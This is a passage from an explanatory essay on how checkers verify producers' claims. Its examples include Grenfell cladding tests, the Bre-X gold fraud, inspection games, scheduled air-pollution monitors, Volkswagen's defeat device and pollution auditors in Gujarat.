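Producers can also choose what to submit for testing. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) describes several examples from the years before the 2017 London fire, which killed 72 people. Arconic, which made the tower's cladding panels, had them tested in two forms. Flat panels fixed with rivets did reasonably well, but panels folded into a box shape, called cassettes, burned far more fiercely. Arconic didn't give the cassette result to the body that certified the product in Britain, and the panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. Celotex, which made most of the insulation,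 passed a large fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards on the test wall, then marketed the insulation without mentioning the boards. In both cases the fire test was real, but it measured something other than what the builders were going to put on the tower.

### What it costs to fake

Grossman and Milgrom assume that the producer can't fake evidence at all. If every producer could fake it cheaply, easily and safely, the evidence would be useless, because good and bad producers would all supply the same thing. Most real evidence lies between these extremes. Faking it takes money or skill, or carries some risk, and the checker can sometimes design the test with that in mind.

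*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for a checker to use when the producer can secretly alter the test's inputs, at a cost. The pass mark is higher than the standard the checker cares about, yet some products that fall short of that standard still pass.

Suppose a regulator wants to approve products with a true score of at least 50 out of 100. Approval is worth $10 million to the producer, and each point of faking costs $1 million. If the pass mark is 50, producers can profitably fake the missing points for any product with a true score above 40. If the regulator raises the mark to 60, faking is profitable only for products with a true score above 50. The regulator then approves the right products, although the producers of many of them have faked part of the score.

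If approval is worth $60 million, the regulator would need a pass mark of 110, which the scale doesn't allow. Even with a mark of 100, the producer of a product with a true score of 49 gains by faking, because it spends $51 million to win $60 million. But if the regulator gives products that honestly score 49 a 20% chance of approval, honesty is worth $12 million on average, while faking is worth only $9 million. The regulator then approves a fifth of these products instead of all of them.

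A regulator is unlikely to announce such a policy for cars or medicines. It is usually more practical to make faking harder or to make it visible. Perez-Richet and Skreta's 2020 draft shows that if the checker can observe how the producer falsifies, the best test gives the checker at least half of what it would gain from knowing the truth.

Faking evidence can cost very little compared with what is at stake. In the mid-1990s a small Canadian company, Bre-X, claimed to have found one of the world's largest gold deposits at Busang, in Indonesia. Such ore contains only two or three grams of gold per tonne, so faking a ten-kilogram sample of crushed rock takes 20 or 30 milligrams of gold, worth well under a dollar at the time. Somebody added gold to thousands of samples before they reached the laboratory. The laboratory correctly measured the gold it received, and investors valued Bre-X at several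 billion dollars.

Mining companies normally keep half of each cylinder of rock they drill so that others can test it later. Bre-X crushed nearly all of its rock. The fraud collapsed in 1997, after the American company Freeport-McMoRan, which was considering a partnership, drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found hardly any gold. It is easy to add gold to a bag of crushed rock, but nobody could have added it to the ground wherever Freeport might drill. The laboratory methods were the same as before, but this time the checker had collected the samples.

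### Asking to see the patients' data

A journal can't collect its own data on a trial without running the trial again, but it can ask for evidence that is harder to fake than a paper. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, did this for the trials submitted to the journal from February 2017 to March 2020. He reported what he found in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020).

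A paper on a trial typically summarises about five characteristics of the patients before treatment, such as age and weight, with an average and a measure of spread for each. The spreadsheets of individual patient data that Carlisle obtained had a median of 4,559 cells. Inventing thousands of values that vary as real patients do is much harder than inventing a few plausible averages. Carlisle looked for copied blocks, repeated sequences, impossible values and suspicious patterns in the final digits. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were so extensive that the journal would have had to retract the paper.

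| | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data seen | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Patient data not seen | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

One trial shows how much the spreadsheets mattered. The journal provisionally accepted it in September 2018, and Carlisle edited it through five revisions. The journal published it in March 2019, the month he began routinely asking for data. When he received the spreadsheet and sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found that somebody had copied whole segments. The analysis took him more than 24 hours.

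The 44% and the 2% do not come from comparable groups, however. At first Carlisle asked for data only when a trial looked suspicious, for example because its results were incredible or its authors had submitted false data before. He asked for it in only 16 of the first 314 trials. After the journal had great difficulty getting universities to investigate suspicious work, it began in early 2019 to request data for every trial from Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, the countries that sent it the most manuscripts. Of the remaining 212 trials, 137 came under scrutiny, either under this policy or because of particular concerns.

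The early suspicion explains little of the gap, because few of the 153 trials date from that period. In the editorial *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (2020), John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of science, gives separate figures for the seven countries after the change. These add up to 48 trials with false data out of 108, which is also 44%. The choice of countries is a bigger problem, because Carlisle seldom saw data from anywhere else. The 2% may be low partly because the other trials were better and partly because he couldn't see what was wrong with them.

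A fairer comparison keeps the countries the same. Carlisle's counts by country show he found false data in 12 of 184 trials from those seven countries before the change, when he had data for only 13 of the trials. Afterwards he found it in 50 of 126, with data for 108. The rate rose about sixfold, from about 7% to about 40%, whereas the two headline figures differ twentyfold. Some of the rise could come from Carlisle getting better at detecting false data. But when he compared trials statistically, the date of submission made no clear difference once he had allowed for whether he had seen the data.

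Carlisle counted incorrect calculations as false data, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud. He judged each trial by himself and knew where it came from, which he acknowledges may have biased him against Chinese and Egyptian submissions. Ioannidis notes that nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed with him. Carlisle may also have missed some false data, since he sometimes found it only on a second or third look. Ioannidis thinks that he caught mainly the crude cases, such as spreadsheets with large blocks pasted in, and that more skilful fabricators would have escaped detection.

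The editorial's title overstates the evidence. Ioannidis applied the journal's rates to all the trials registered in the seven countries and estimated that almost 90,000 of them contain false data. He then raised the figure to between 200,000 and 300,000 to allow for unregistered trials. The rate for Iran's 27,064 registered trials comes from four spreadsheets. Trials that researchers send to one British anaesthesia journal may also have a higher or lower rate of false data than the rest of a country's research.

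Bramley and colleagues' 209 trials came from the last 13 months of Carlisle's period, so they do not independently confirm his findings. The trials that would have merited retraction were all single-centre trials and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise the researchers couldn't reliably tell them from the rest. This is one reason to ask everyone for data instead of relying on an editor's suspicions. Another reason is that most of the trials Carlisle found to have false data had summary tables that looked statistically ordinary.

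*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) describes nine months in 2023 and 2024 when an editor at the journal requested patient data for every trial sent to peer review. Of 68 groups of authors in the final analysis, 59 supplied data. For six trials, authors prompted only by the request reported errors they wanted to correct. Another group withdrew its paper without sending any data. Bramley didn't examine the spreadsheets for fabrication, so the study can't show how many were false.

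Asking every author for patient data comes close to restoring the conditions for unravelling. A completed trial must have patient data, so authors who send none can't claim there was nothing to send. They may still have a good reason to refuse, and one group cited ethical concerns. But an editor who has received data from 87% of authors can reasonably be more suspicious of the rest. Authors can also submit a rejected paper to another journal. About a third of the trials in which Carlisle found false data had been published by the time he wrote, mostly in other journals, whose editors may never have seen the spreadsheets.

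### Evidence from people the producer does not control

People who took part in the work or saw it happen can often expose a fraud that the documents conceal. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employers' expense. Perpetrators created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and altered real ones in 33%. Only 11% involved no concealment. Yet 43% of the cases came to light through a tip, nearly three times as many as through internal audit, the next most common route.

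Employees supplied 55% of the fraud tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. These people have evidence that the auditor didn't request and the perpetrator didn't select. If the perpetrator forges an invoice, the supplier still knows it never sent one, and a warehouse worker may know that the goods listed on it never arrived.

External audits uncovered about 2% of the fraud cases, even though 83% of the victims had their financial statements externally audited. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors, because about 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and the median loss was $104,000, which is often too small to matter to a large company's accounts. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are much closer to what auditors are there to check. The frauds that external auditors found were larger than average. ACFE also notes that companies often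 have these audits because regulators require them, and that the audits mainly serve purposes other than catching fraud.

Companies should probably encourage tips, but some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. ACFE states that employees at organisations with fraud training were more than twice as likely to provide a tip that exposed a fraud. It bases this on the finding that 71% of the employees who gave such tips worked at organisations with training, and 29% at organisations without it. But 67% of all the victim organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained workplaces even if training did nothing. Relative to the number of cases, employee tips were only about 20% more common where there was training.

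Organisations with a hotline or similar channel had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 at those without, and their frauds ended about six months sooner. Hotlines may well help, but organisations that set them up also tend to have other controls. Among victims with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline and 92% an internal audit department, compared with 24% and 38% of smaller ones.

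A more basic limit is that the survey includes only cases that somebody detected and a fraud examiner investigated and chose to report. Tips opened 43% of those cases, which doesn't mean that tips expose 43% of all fraud. If only a third of frauds come to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for large American companies, and tips account for 43% of those, then tips expose about one fraud in seven. This is only an illustration, because the two figures cover different kinds of fraud. Undetected cases probably also differ from detected ones, because a tip requires a witness outside the scheme who is willing to speak. An executive who acts alone, or who has brought in everyone who might notice, is less likely to appear in ACFE's data.

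## Inspecting a sample when the producer can anticipate it

Even a checker with access to all the evidence can rarely examine all of it. Auditors read a small fraction of a large company's invoices, and environmental agencies can't measure the air everywhere at every hour. Both examine a sample and judge the rest by it. How well this works depends on how the flaws are spread and on whether the producer can guess what the sample will contain.

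### What a random sample catches

Suppose that k of the N items in a batch are flawed. An inspector picks n items at random and recognises any flawed item she examines. Her chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no flawed item.

If 20 of a company's 1,000 invoices are false and the inspector checks 50, she has about a 64.5% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance she would have to check 138. The size of the batch hardly matters if the proportion of false invoices stays the same. With 2,000 false invoices among 100,000, a sample of 50 still has about a 64% chance of including one, which is why sampling is so useful to people who check large organisations.

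Suppose the embezzler takes the same $20,000 with a single false invoice instead of those 20 for $1,000 each. The inspector then has only a 5% chance of finding the false invoice, and she would have to check 950 invoices to have a 95% chance.

She can undo this by sampling dollars instead of invoices. If the invoices total $1 million, she picks 50 of those dollars at random and examines the invoices they belong to. False invoices account for 2% of the dollars whether there are 20 of them or one, so her chance of picking at least one false invoice is about 64% either way. But this works only because the false amount appears on the invoice. She can't pick a debt that the company has left out of its books, because it adds no dollars to the total. Computer scientists solve the problem of the single flaw more thoroughly by rewriting proofs so that reading a few random places is enough to expose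 an error.

If the embezzler knows which invoices the inspector will check, her chance of catching him is zero, even if she checks 999 of the 1,000. He is just as safe if he knows only that she never picks invoices from one small branch office.

### The inspection game

Usually the producer has to gamble on whether anyone will look. The inspector gambles too, because inspections cost money and many find nothing. Mathematicians study this situation with inspection games, which began with work on arms control in the 1960s and now cover auditing, insurance and pollution (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

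In a simple version, the producer decides whether to violate a rule and the inspector decides whether to look, each without knowing what the other will do. The producer gains g from an undetected violation and pays a fine f if caught. An inspection costs c, and catching a violation averts harm h, which is larger than c.

| | Producer complies | Producer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | Producer 0, inspector −c | Producer −f, inspector −c |
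| Inspector does not look | Producer 0, inspector 0 | Producer g, inspector −h |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always looks, the producer complies, so the inspector is wasting money and should stop. But then the producer will violate, and the inspector should start again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, at rates where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour (a Nash equilibrium).

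Suppose the inspector looks with probability p. Violating is worth exactly as much as complying when (1 − p)g = pf, which gives

p = g / (g + f).

If the producer violates with probability q, an inspection averts qh of harm on average. It is worth exactly what it costs when

q = c / h.

With g = 10, f = 90, c = 1 and h = 20, the inspector looks 10% of the time and the producer violates 5% of the time.

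The fine does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. Raising it from 90 to 190 halves the inspection rate to 5%, but the producer still violates 5% of the time. If violations became any rarer, inspections would not be worth their cost, so the inspector would stop and the producer could violate freely. Because the larger fine leads to fewer inspections, the share of occasions with an undetected violation rises slightly, from 4.5% to 4.75%. Halving the cost of an inspection, by contrast, would halve the violation rate.

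This depends on the inspector not keeping the fines. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket checks on public transport, where the operator keeps them. Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and checking a passenger costs €1.20. In equilibrium, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2% of passengers don't pay. Doubling the fine halves both figures, because inspections now cover their cost even when fare dodgers are rarer.

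In Avenhaus's equilibrium the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the city's ticket inspectors brought in only about half their cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could reach them.

### Announcing the rate but not the dates

An inspector can do much better by committing to a rate in advance. Suppose she announces that she will inspect 11% of the time, and the producer believes her. A violation is then worth 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1 to the producer on average, so the producer complies. She spends 0.11 on average and suffers no harm. Without the commitment, inspections and missed violations together cost her an average of 1. With the commitment, a larger fine also helps. If the fine were 190, announcing a rate of 6% would be enough.

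The promise is hard to keep because, if everyone complies, the inspections find nothing and somebody will propose cutting them to save money. Producers who expect the cut won't be deterred. A law that requires a certain number of inspections, or a budget that the inspector can't spend on anything else, makes the promise easier to believe. Many real inspectorates probably have something like this already, because their budgets don't shrink whenever fines go up. The prediction that larger fines don't deter therefore fits such inspectorates poorly.

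Avenhaus mentions that arms-control officials complain when theorists assume that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He replies that anyone who wants to show that a state will comply must work out what it would gain by cheating.

The inspector must announce the rate of visits without revealing the dates, and even a random schedule can reveal them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and a producer who can count them. Suppose there is one visit a year, the producer wants to violate the rule in one month, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain. The inspector's best schedule gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 13 chance of the visit, and the last month a 2 in 13 chance.

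Once the inspector has come in March, though, the producer knows that nobody will return until January. On average, the producer can still get 11/13, or about 85%, of what the violation would be worth if there were no inspector. If the inspector commits to the schedule in advance, the producer complies only while a visit remains. The inspector could avoid this by deciding each month separately whether to visit, with the same probability every time, but would then have to accept several visits in some years and none in others.

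### Inspections that miss the violation

So far the inspector has caught every violation she looked at. Suppose instead that an inspection finds a violation only 8% of the time. Even if she inspects constantly, a violation is worth

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2

to the producer, who will therefore always violate. The inspector should keep inspecting, because an 8% chance of averting a harm of 20 is worth 1.6 and costs only 1. In this equilibrium she inspects every time, the producer violates every time, and 92% of the violations succeed.

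Inspection deters a violation only if the overall chance of catching it is greater than g / (g + f). That chance is the inspection rate multiplied by the detection rate, and with the original numbers it must exceed 10%. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. An inspection that detects 8% of violations falls short even if it is constant, but it would deter if the fine were above 115. If a third of frauds come to light, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for large American companies, the penalty must be more than twice the gain to deter fraud.

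Inspectors can often catch more violations by using a more sensitive test, but such a test also flags more honest producers. Avenhaus shows that these false alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter violations. Suppose that constant inspection wrongly flags an honest producer 10% of the time, and that the producer loses 20 clearing its name. An honest producer then loses 2 on average. To deter violations, violating must be worse than losing 2, so the detection rate has to be above 12% instead of 10%.

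### Air monitors that run every sixth day

The theory predicts that a producer who knows the inspection schedule will behave well only when someone is checking. This is hard to test because usually nobody measures what happens the rest of the time. American air pollution is an exception because satellites pass over every day.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter and costlier rules, and its state can lose federal road funding. In the early 1990s, running a particle monitor cost about $41,000 a year for daily sampling and $21,000 for sampling every sixth day, so the EPA let many sites sample every sixth day. It published the monitoring schedule a year ahead.

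Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite measurements of haze around these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013. Haze was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean.

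The six-day cycle makes this evidence unusually convincing. The monitored day falls on a Monday one week and a Sunday the next, so commuting can't explain the gap, and the weather doesn't follow the EPA's schedule. Zou also found no gap at sites that monitored every day, and the gap disappeared after a monitor closed permanently. The changes after those closures suggest that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days rather than moving the same pollution to other days.

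It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges whole counties by these monitors, so a single factory has little reason to act alone. Zou looked at 346 cities and metropolitan areas that issue warnings when the air is bad, asking residents to pollute less. These areas were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which suggests that local governments played a part. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many makers of wood products, a polluting industry whose plants often run below capacity and can choose when to operate. But the satellite can't identify individual polluters, so neither finding shows that anyone in particular was gaming the schedule.

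The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later did its own analysis. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) used pollution estimates for 2014 to 2020 that combine satellite, weather and ground data. Pollution was about 4% higher when monitors meant to run daily were offline, and about 9% higher on the off days of monitors that run every third day. The Inspector General states that this does not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

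These gaps are larger than Zou's average, but they are weaker evidence of gaming because the calculation accounted only for whether the monitor was on and included days with wildfire smoke. The two analyses also differ on where the problem is. Zou found the gap at every-sixth-day monitors, but the Inspector General's result for those monitors was inconclusive. Zou found no overall gap at every-third-day monitors, but did find one at sites far from any daily monitor.

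A site-by-site check helps distinguish the two figures. Among 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 had significantly dirtier air when the monitor was off and only 17 when it was on, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Among 609 daily sites, the numbers were 22 and 24, which gives no sign of concealment. Under a looser statistical test, 71 daily sites had dirtier air when the monitor was off and 43 when it was on, but the 4% figure is still poor evidence that anyone was hiding pollution. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

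The Inspector General advised the EPA to restrict the schedule to the agencies and laboratories that need it. The EPA had already stopped posting it in December 2024, after the Inspector General raised the issue. This should make gaming harder for factories. But state and local agencies, which are part of the governments that Zou's warnings implicate, still receive the schedule. Anyone who learns one date in a three-day cycle can work out the rest.

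Measuring every day would be better, and it no longer costs more. The Inspector General puts the average cost of a continuous monitor at $22,456 a year, compared with $41,151 for a filter-based one. The share of fine-particle sites with intermittent schedules fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

However, continuous measurement can give producers a new way to anticipate the check. The Inspector General reports that Texas gave a company air monitor readings every five minutes. According to a news organisation, the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep down the pollution that a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma gave one of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after hearing an allegation that a company was doing this.

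### Monitors that stop before bad days

The EPA typically lets a daily pollution monitor miss up to a quarter of its required readings in any three months, and it ignores the missing days when it decides whether a county has met the limits. In many states the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it can schedule maintenance for days when it expects high levels. The agency is the producer here, because it makes the record that the EPA checks.

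In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days, from three days before the closure until after it ended. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined 21 occasions between 2007 and 2014 when Jersey City warned residents of bad air. The firehouse monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days, but that rate was about a third lower on days with a warning. To see whether this could be a coincidence, Mu and colleagues gave the warnings random dates and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a change as large as the real one in the week around the warning.

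Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, about 68 monitors would look suspicious at the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a list of suspicious monitors proves little. They found more low probabilities than chance would produce. The suspicious monitors also formed clusters in 14 metropolitan areas, although the test took no account of location. A monitor in a county already in breach of the limits was 64% more likely to look suspicious than one elsewhere in the same state.

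EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors then missed that period. This answers the claim that the maintenance helped, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide pollution. The pattern's concentration in counties with the most to lose is better evidence of intent, though the pattern seems to be confined to a minority of places. The EPA's preliminary analysis in 2022, which the Inspector General describes, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors had more missing data on high-pollution days, but found no such tendency in the network as a whole.

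The EPA is unlikely to catch this by spot checks. When it reviewed the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency in 2024, it examined about 20 readings in detail. The Inspector General estimates that the agency would submit 446,004 entries for fine particles alone over the three years that a review covers, including 2,964 codes that explain why a reading is missing. If an agency had misused 100 of those codes, 20 entries drawn at random would have less than a 0.5% chance of including one. Drawing only from the codes would raise the chance to about 50%, but the reviewers would still have to recognise the misuse, and an entry for maintenance looks the same whether or not somebody chose the day to avoid a bad reading. The Inspector General found no improper use of the codes.

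It may be easier to remove the reason for skipping a day. Mu and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with estimates from nearby monitors or satellites. The regulator would then no longer assume that the missing days were like the rest, so a county would gain much less from a missing reading. In their data, nearby monitors could supply estimates for about 39% of the missing fine-particle readings, so many gaps would need another method.

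### A car that recognised its test

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. In the test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds, while its steering wheel hardly moves. When the software detected these conditions, it turned the pollution controls fully on. The controls did much less on the road, where American regulators found that some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

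Choosing cars at random would not have exposed this, because every car passed the laboratory test. The regulators were also sampling each car's driving, and they always tested the same few minutes, which Volkswagen knew in advance. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

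Zou compares the air monitors to the Volkswagen case because in both, pollution fell below its normal level while someone was measuring it. But Volkswagen's software was much more effective than any county government because it could respond within seconds without anyone's cooperation, whereas reducing a city's pollution for a day takes many people.

### Each visit teaches the producer something

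The studies of air monitors relied on existing schedules, but in Chile researchers could vary the inspections themselves. The government bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September, when the fish breeds. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly assigned markets to predictable or unpredictable inspection schedules, with more or less frequent visits. They sent people posing as shoppers to find out who was still selling hake.

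Inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Predictable visits became less effective as vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. Surprisingly, frequent visits were less effective than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that vendors use the visits to learn how inspectors work. Many stopped displaying hake but still sold it out of sight.

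Their model shows how this can happen. Suppose a vendor makes 10 from a day's sales of hake, keeps the money even if fined, and faces a fine of 90. If an inspector comes on one day in five, selling openly is worth 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −8, so the vendor stops. Then suppose that after several visits, the vendor learns that inspectors seldom look in the coolers at the back of the stall. Hiding the fish there costs 1 and avoids four fines out of five, so the daily chance of a fine falls from 20% to 4% even though inspectors come just as often. Selling is now worth 10 − 0.04 × 90 − 1 = 5.4, so the vendor starts again.

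According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, infrequent and unpredictable visits were the most cost-effective option, and the fish service later made its inspections less predictable. The result depends on inspectors using the same routine every time, so it does not show that inspecting less is better in general. The inspectors might have done better to change where they looked.

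### When everyone knows the auditors are coming

Inspecting everyone leaves producers no sample to anticipate. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested how much this achieves in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. In randomly selected subdistricts, officials learned before construction started that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

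To measure how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. He used other surveys to find local prices and wages. He also built four short roads to see how much material disappears without theft. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers before the engineers arrived, so officials had no reason to build the road with this inspection in mind.

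In the villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages with one. The difference of about 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and it shrinks to 4.8 points in one version of the analysis. But when Olken included smaller works such as drains and retaining walls, the reduction was about nine points and statistically significant in every version. The engineers came before the final round of audits, and villages that the auditors had already visited did no better than those still waiting. The reduction therefore seems to have come mostly from the threat of an audit.

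Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared, although an audit was certain. The auditors do not seem to have been wholly corrupt, because their assessments tended to agree with those of Olken's engineers. They reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. For example, half of the villages had not kept their expense ledger properly, and 17% lacked some receipts. Missing receipts are suspicious, but a prosecutor needs to show that somebody stole the money. Villages with worse paperwork did lose more, but the auditors' scores for a road's physical condition had no clear relation to how much money was missing. Officials mostly stole by overstating how much material they had used, which is hard to detect from the road's surface.

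Some officials may also have switched to a kind of corruption that the auditors didn't check. In villages with a guaranteed audit, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since about 30% of households across all the villages had such work. Olken admits that officials under scrutiny might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but he thinks favouritism is more likely, partly because relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

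Punishment was also weak. Village officials were rarely prosecuted and mainly risked embarrassment or losing an election. Olken estimates that a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced re-election within two years. He did not assign the elections at random, so other differences between the villages could explain part of this. But the result fits the inspection game, in which a guaranteed visit deters violations only if it is likely enough to expose them and the penalty is large enough.

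A sample can therefore deter deliberate violations when producers can't predict it, when an inspection usually finds what is wrong, and when the penalty exceeds the gain from the violation. A heavier penalty can make up for rare visits or an insensitive test, as long as producers have some chance of getting caught. It can't help on a day when a factory's operators know the monitor is off, or when a car performs perfectly in the only test it will ever undergo.

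## When the verifier gains by passing the work

In an inspection game, the inspector wants to catch violations and skips inspections only because they take resources. Many real checkers have a reason not to catch violations, because the producer they check is also their customer. Companies hire their own auditors, and drivers in New York choose which garage tests their car's emissions.

A verifier is open to capture when it gains more by passing flawed work than by reporting the flaws. This can happen without a bribe or even a conversation. If the producer chooses the verifier, pays it and can replace it next year, the verifier can work out that an unfavourable report would put its income at risk.

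### What an honest report costs

Suppose an audit firm finds a serious flaw in a client's accounts. If it reports the flaw, it loses the client, whose future fees are worth $1 million. If it passes the accounts, it keeps the client, but lawsuits and lost business will cost it $10 million if the flaw is later discovered.

With a 5% chance of exposure, passing the accounts costs the firm an average of 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000. That is less than the cost of honesty, so a firm that cares only about money will pass them. With a 20% chance, the average cost is $2 million and the firm will report the truth. It switches when the chance of exposure reaches

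(value of the client) / (loss if exposed),

which is 10% here.

How much an honest report costs the firm depends on how the client can respond. If there is only a 30% chance that the client would find a more lenient auditor and leave, an honest report costs $300,000 on average, and even a 5% chance of exposure keeps the firm honest. But if a reputation for leniency would also bring in a second client worth $1 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 20% to keep the firm honest.

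### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The court added safeguards. For example, a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who submit false reports can lose their licences.

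Hardly anyone involved trusted the audits. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator to change this market. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, and a random half of them entered a new system with four changes:

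- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen.
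- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the engineers measured at the same plants.

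| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Implied share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. The last row gives only a rough detection rate, because pollution varies from day to day and the engineers arrived after the auditors.

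The ordinary auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For airborne particles, they placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Most of the cluster therefore came from false reporting, not from plants aiming just under the limit to save money. Under the new system, auditors placed 39% of plants in that range. The engineers found only 14% of those plants there, so some false reporting continued.

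Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on bringing in more honest firms. A firm may have sent different employees to different plants, but it evidently knew how to report pollution accurately and did so more often when the incentives changed. The same comparison is less conclusive when it uses the gap between the auditors' readings and the engineers', because the estimate is about a quarter smaller than for all auditors and could be due to chance.

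Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the ordinary system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This makes sense because the regulator ordered or threatened closure in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

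### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. An auditor who received more money but faced no back-checks could take the money and report as before. Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business.

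Auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus can't explain the whole improvement. But the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

### The price of a good credit rating

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to miss its debt payments. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to many complex securities that they later downgraded severely.

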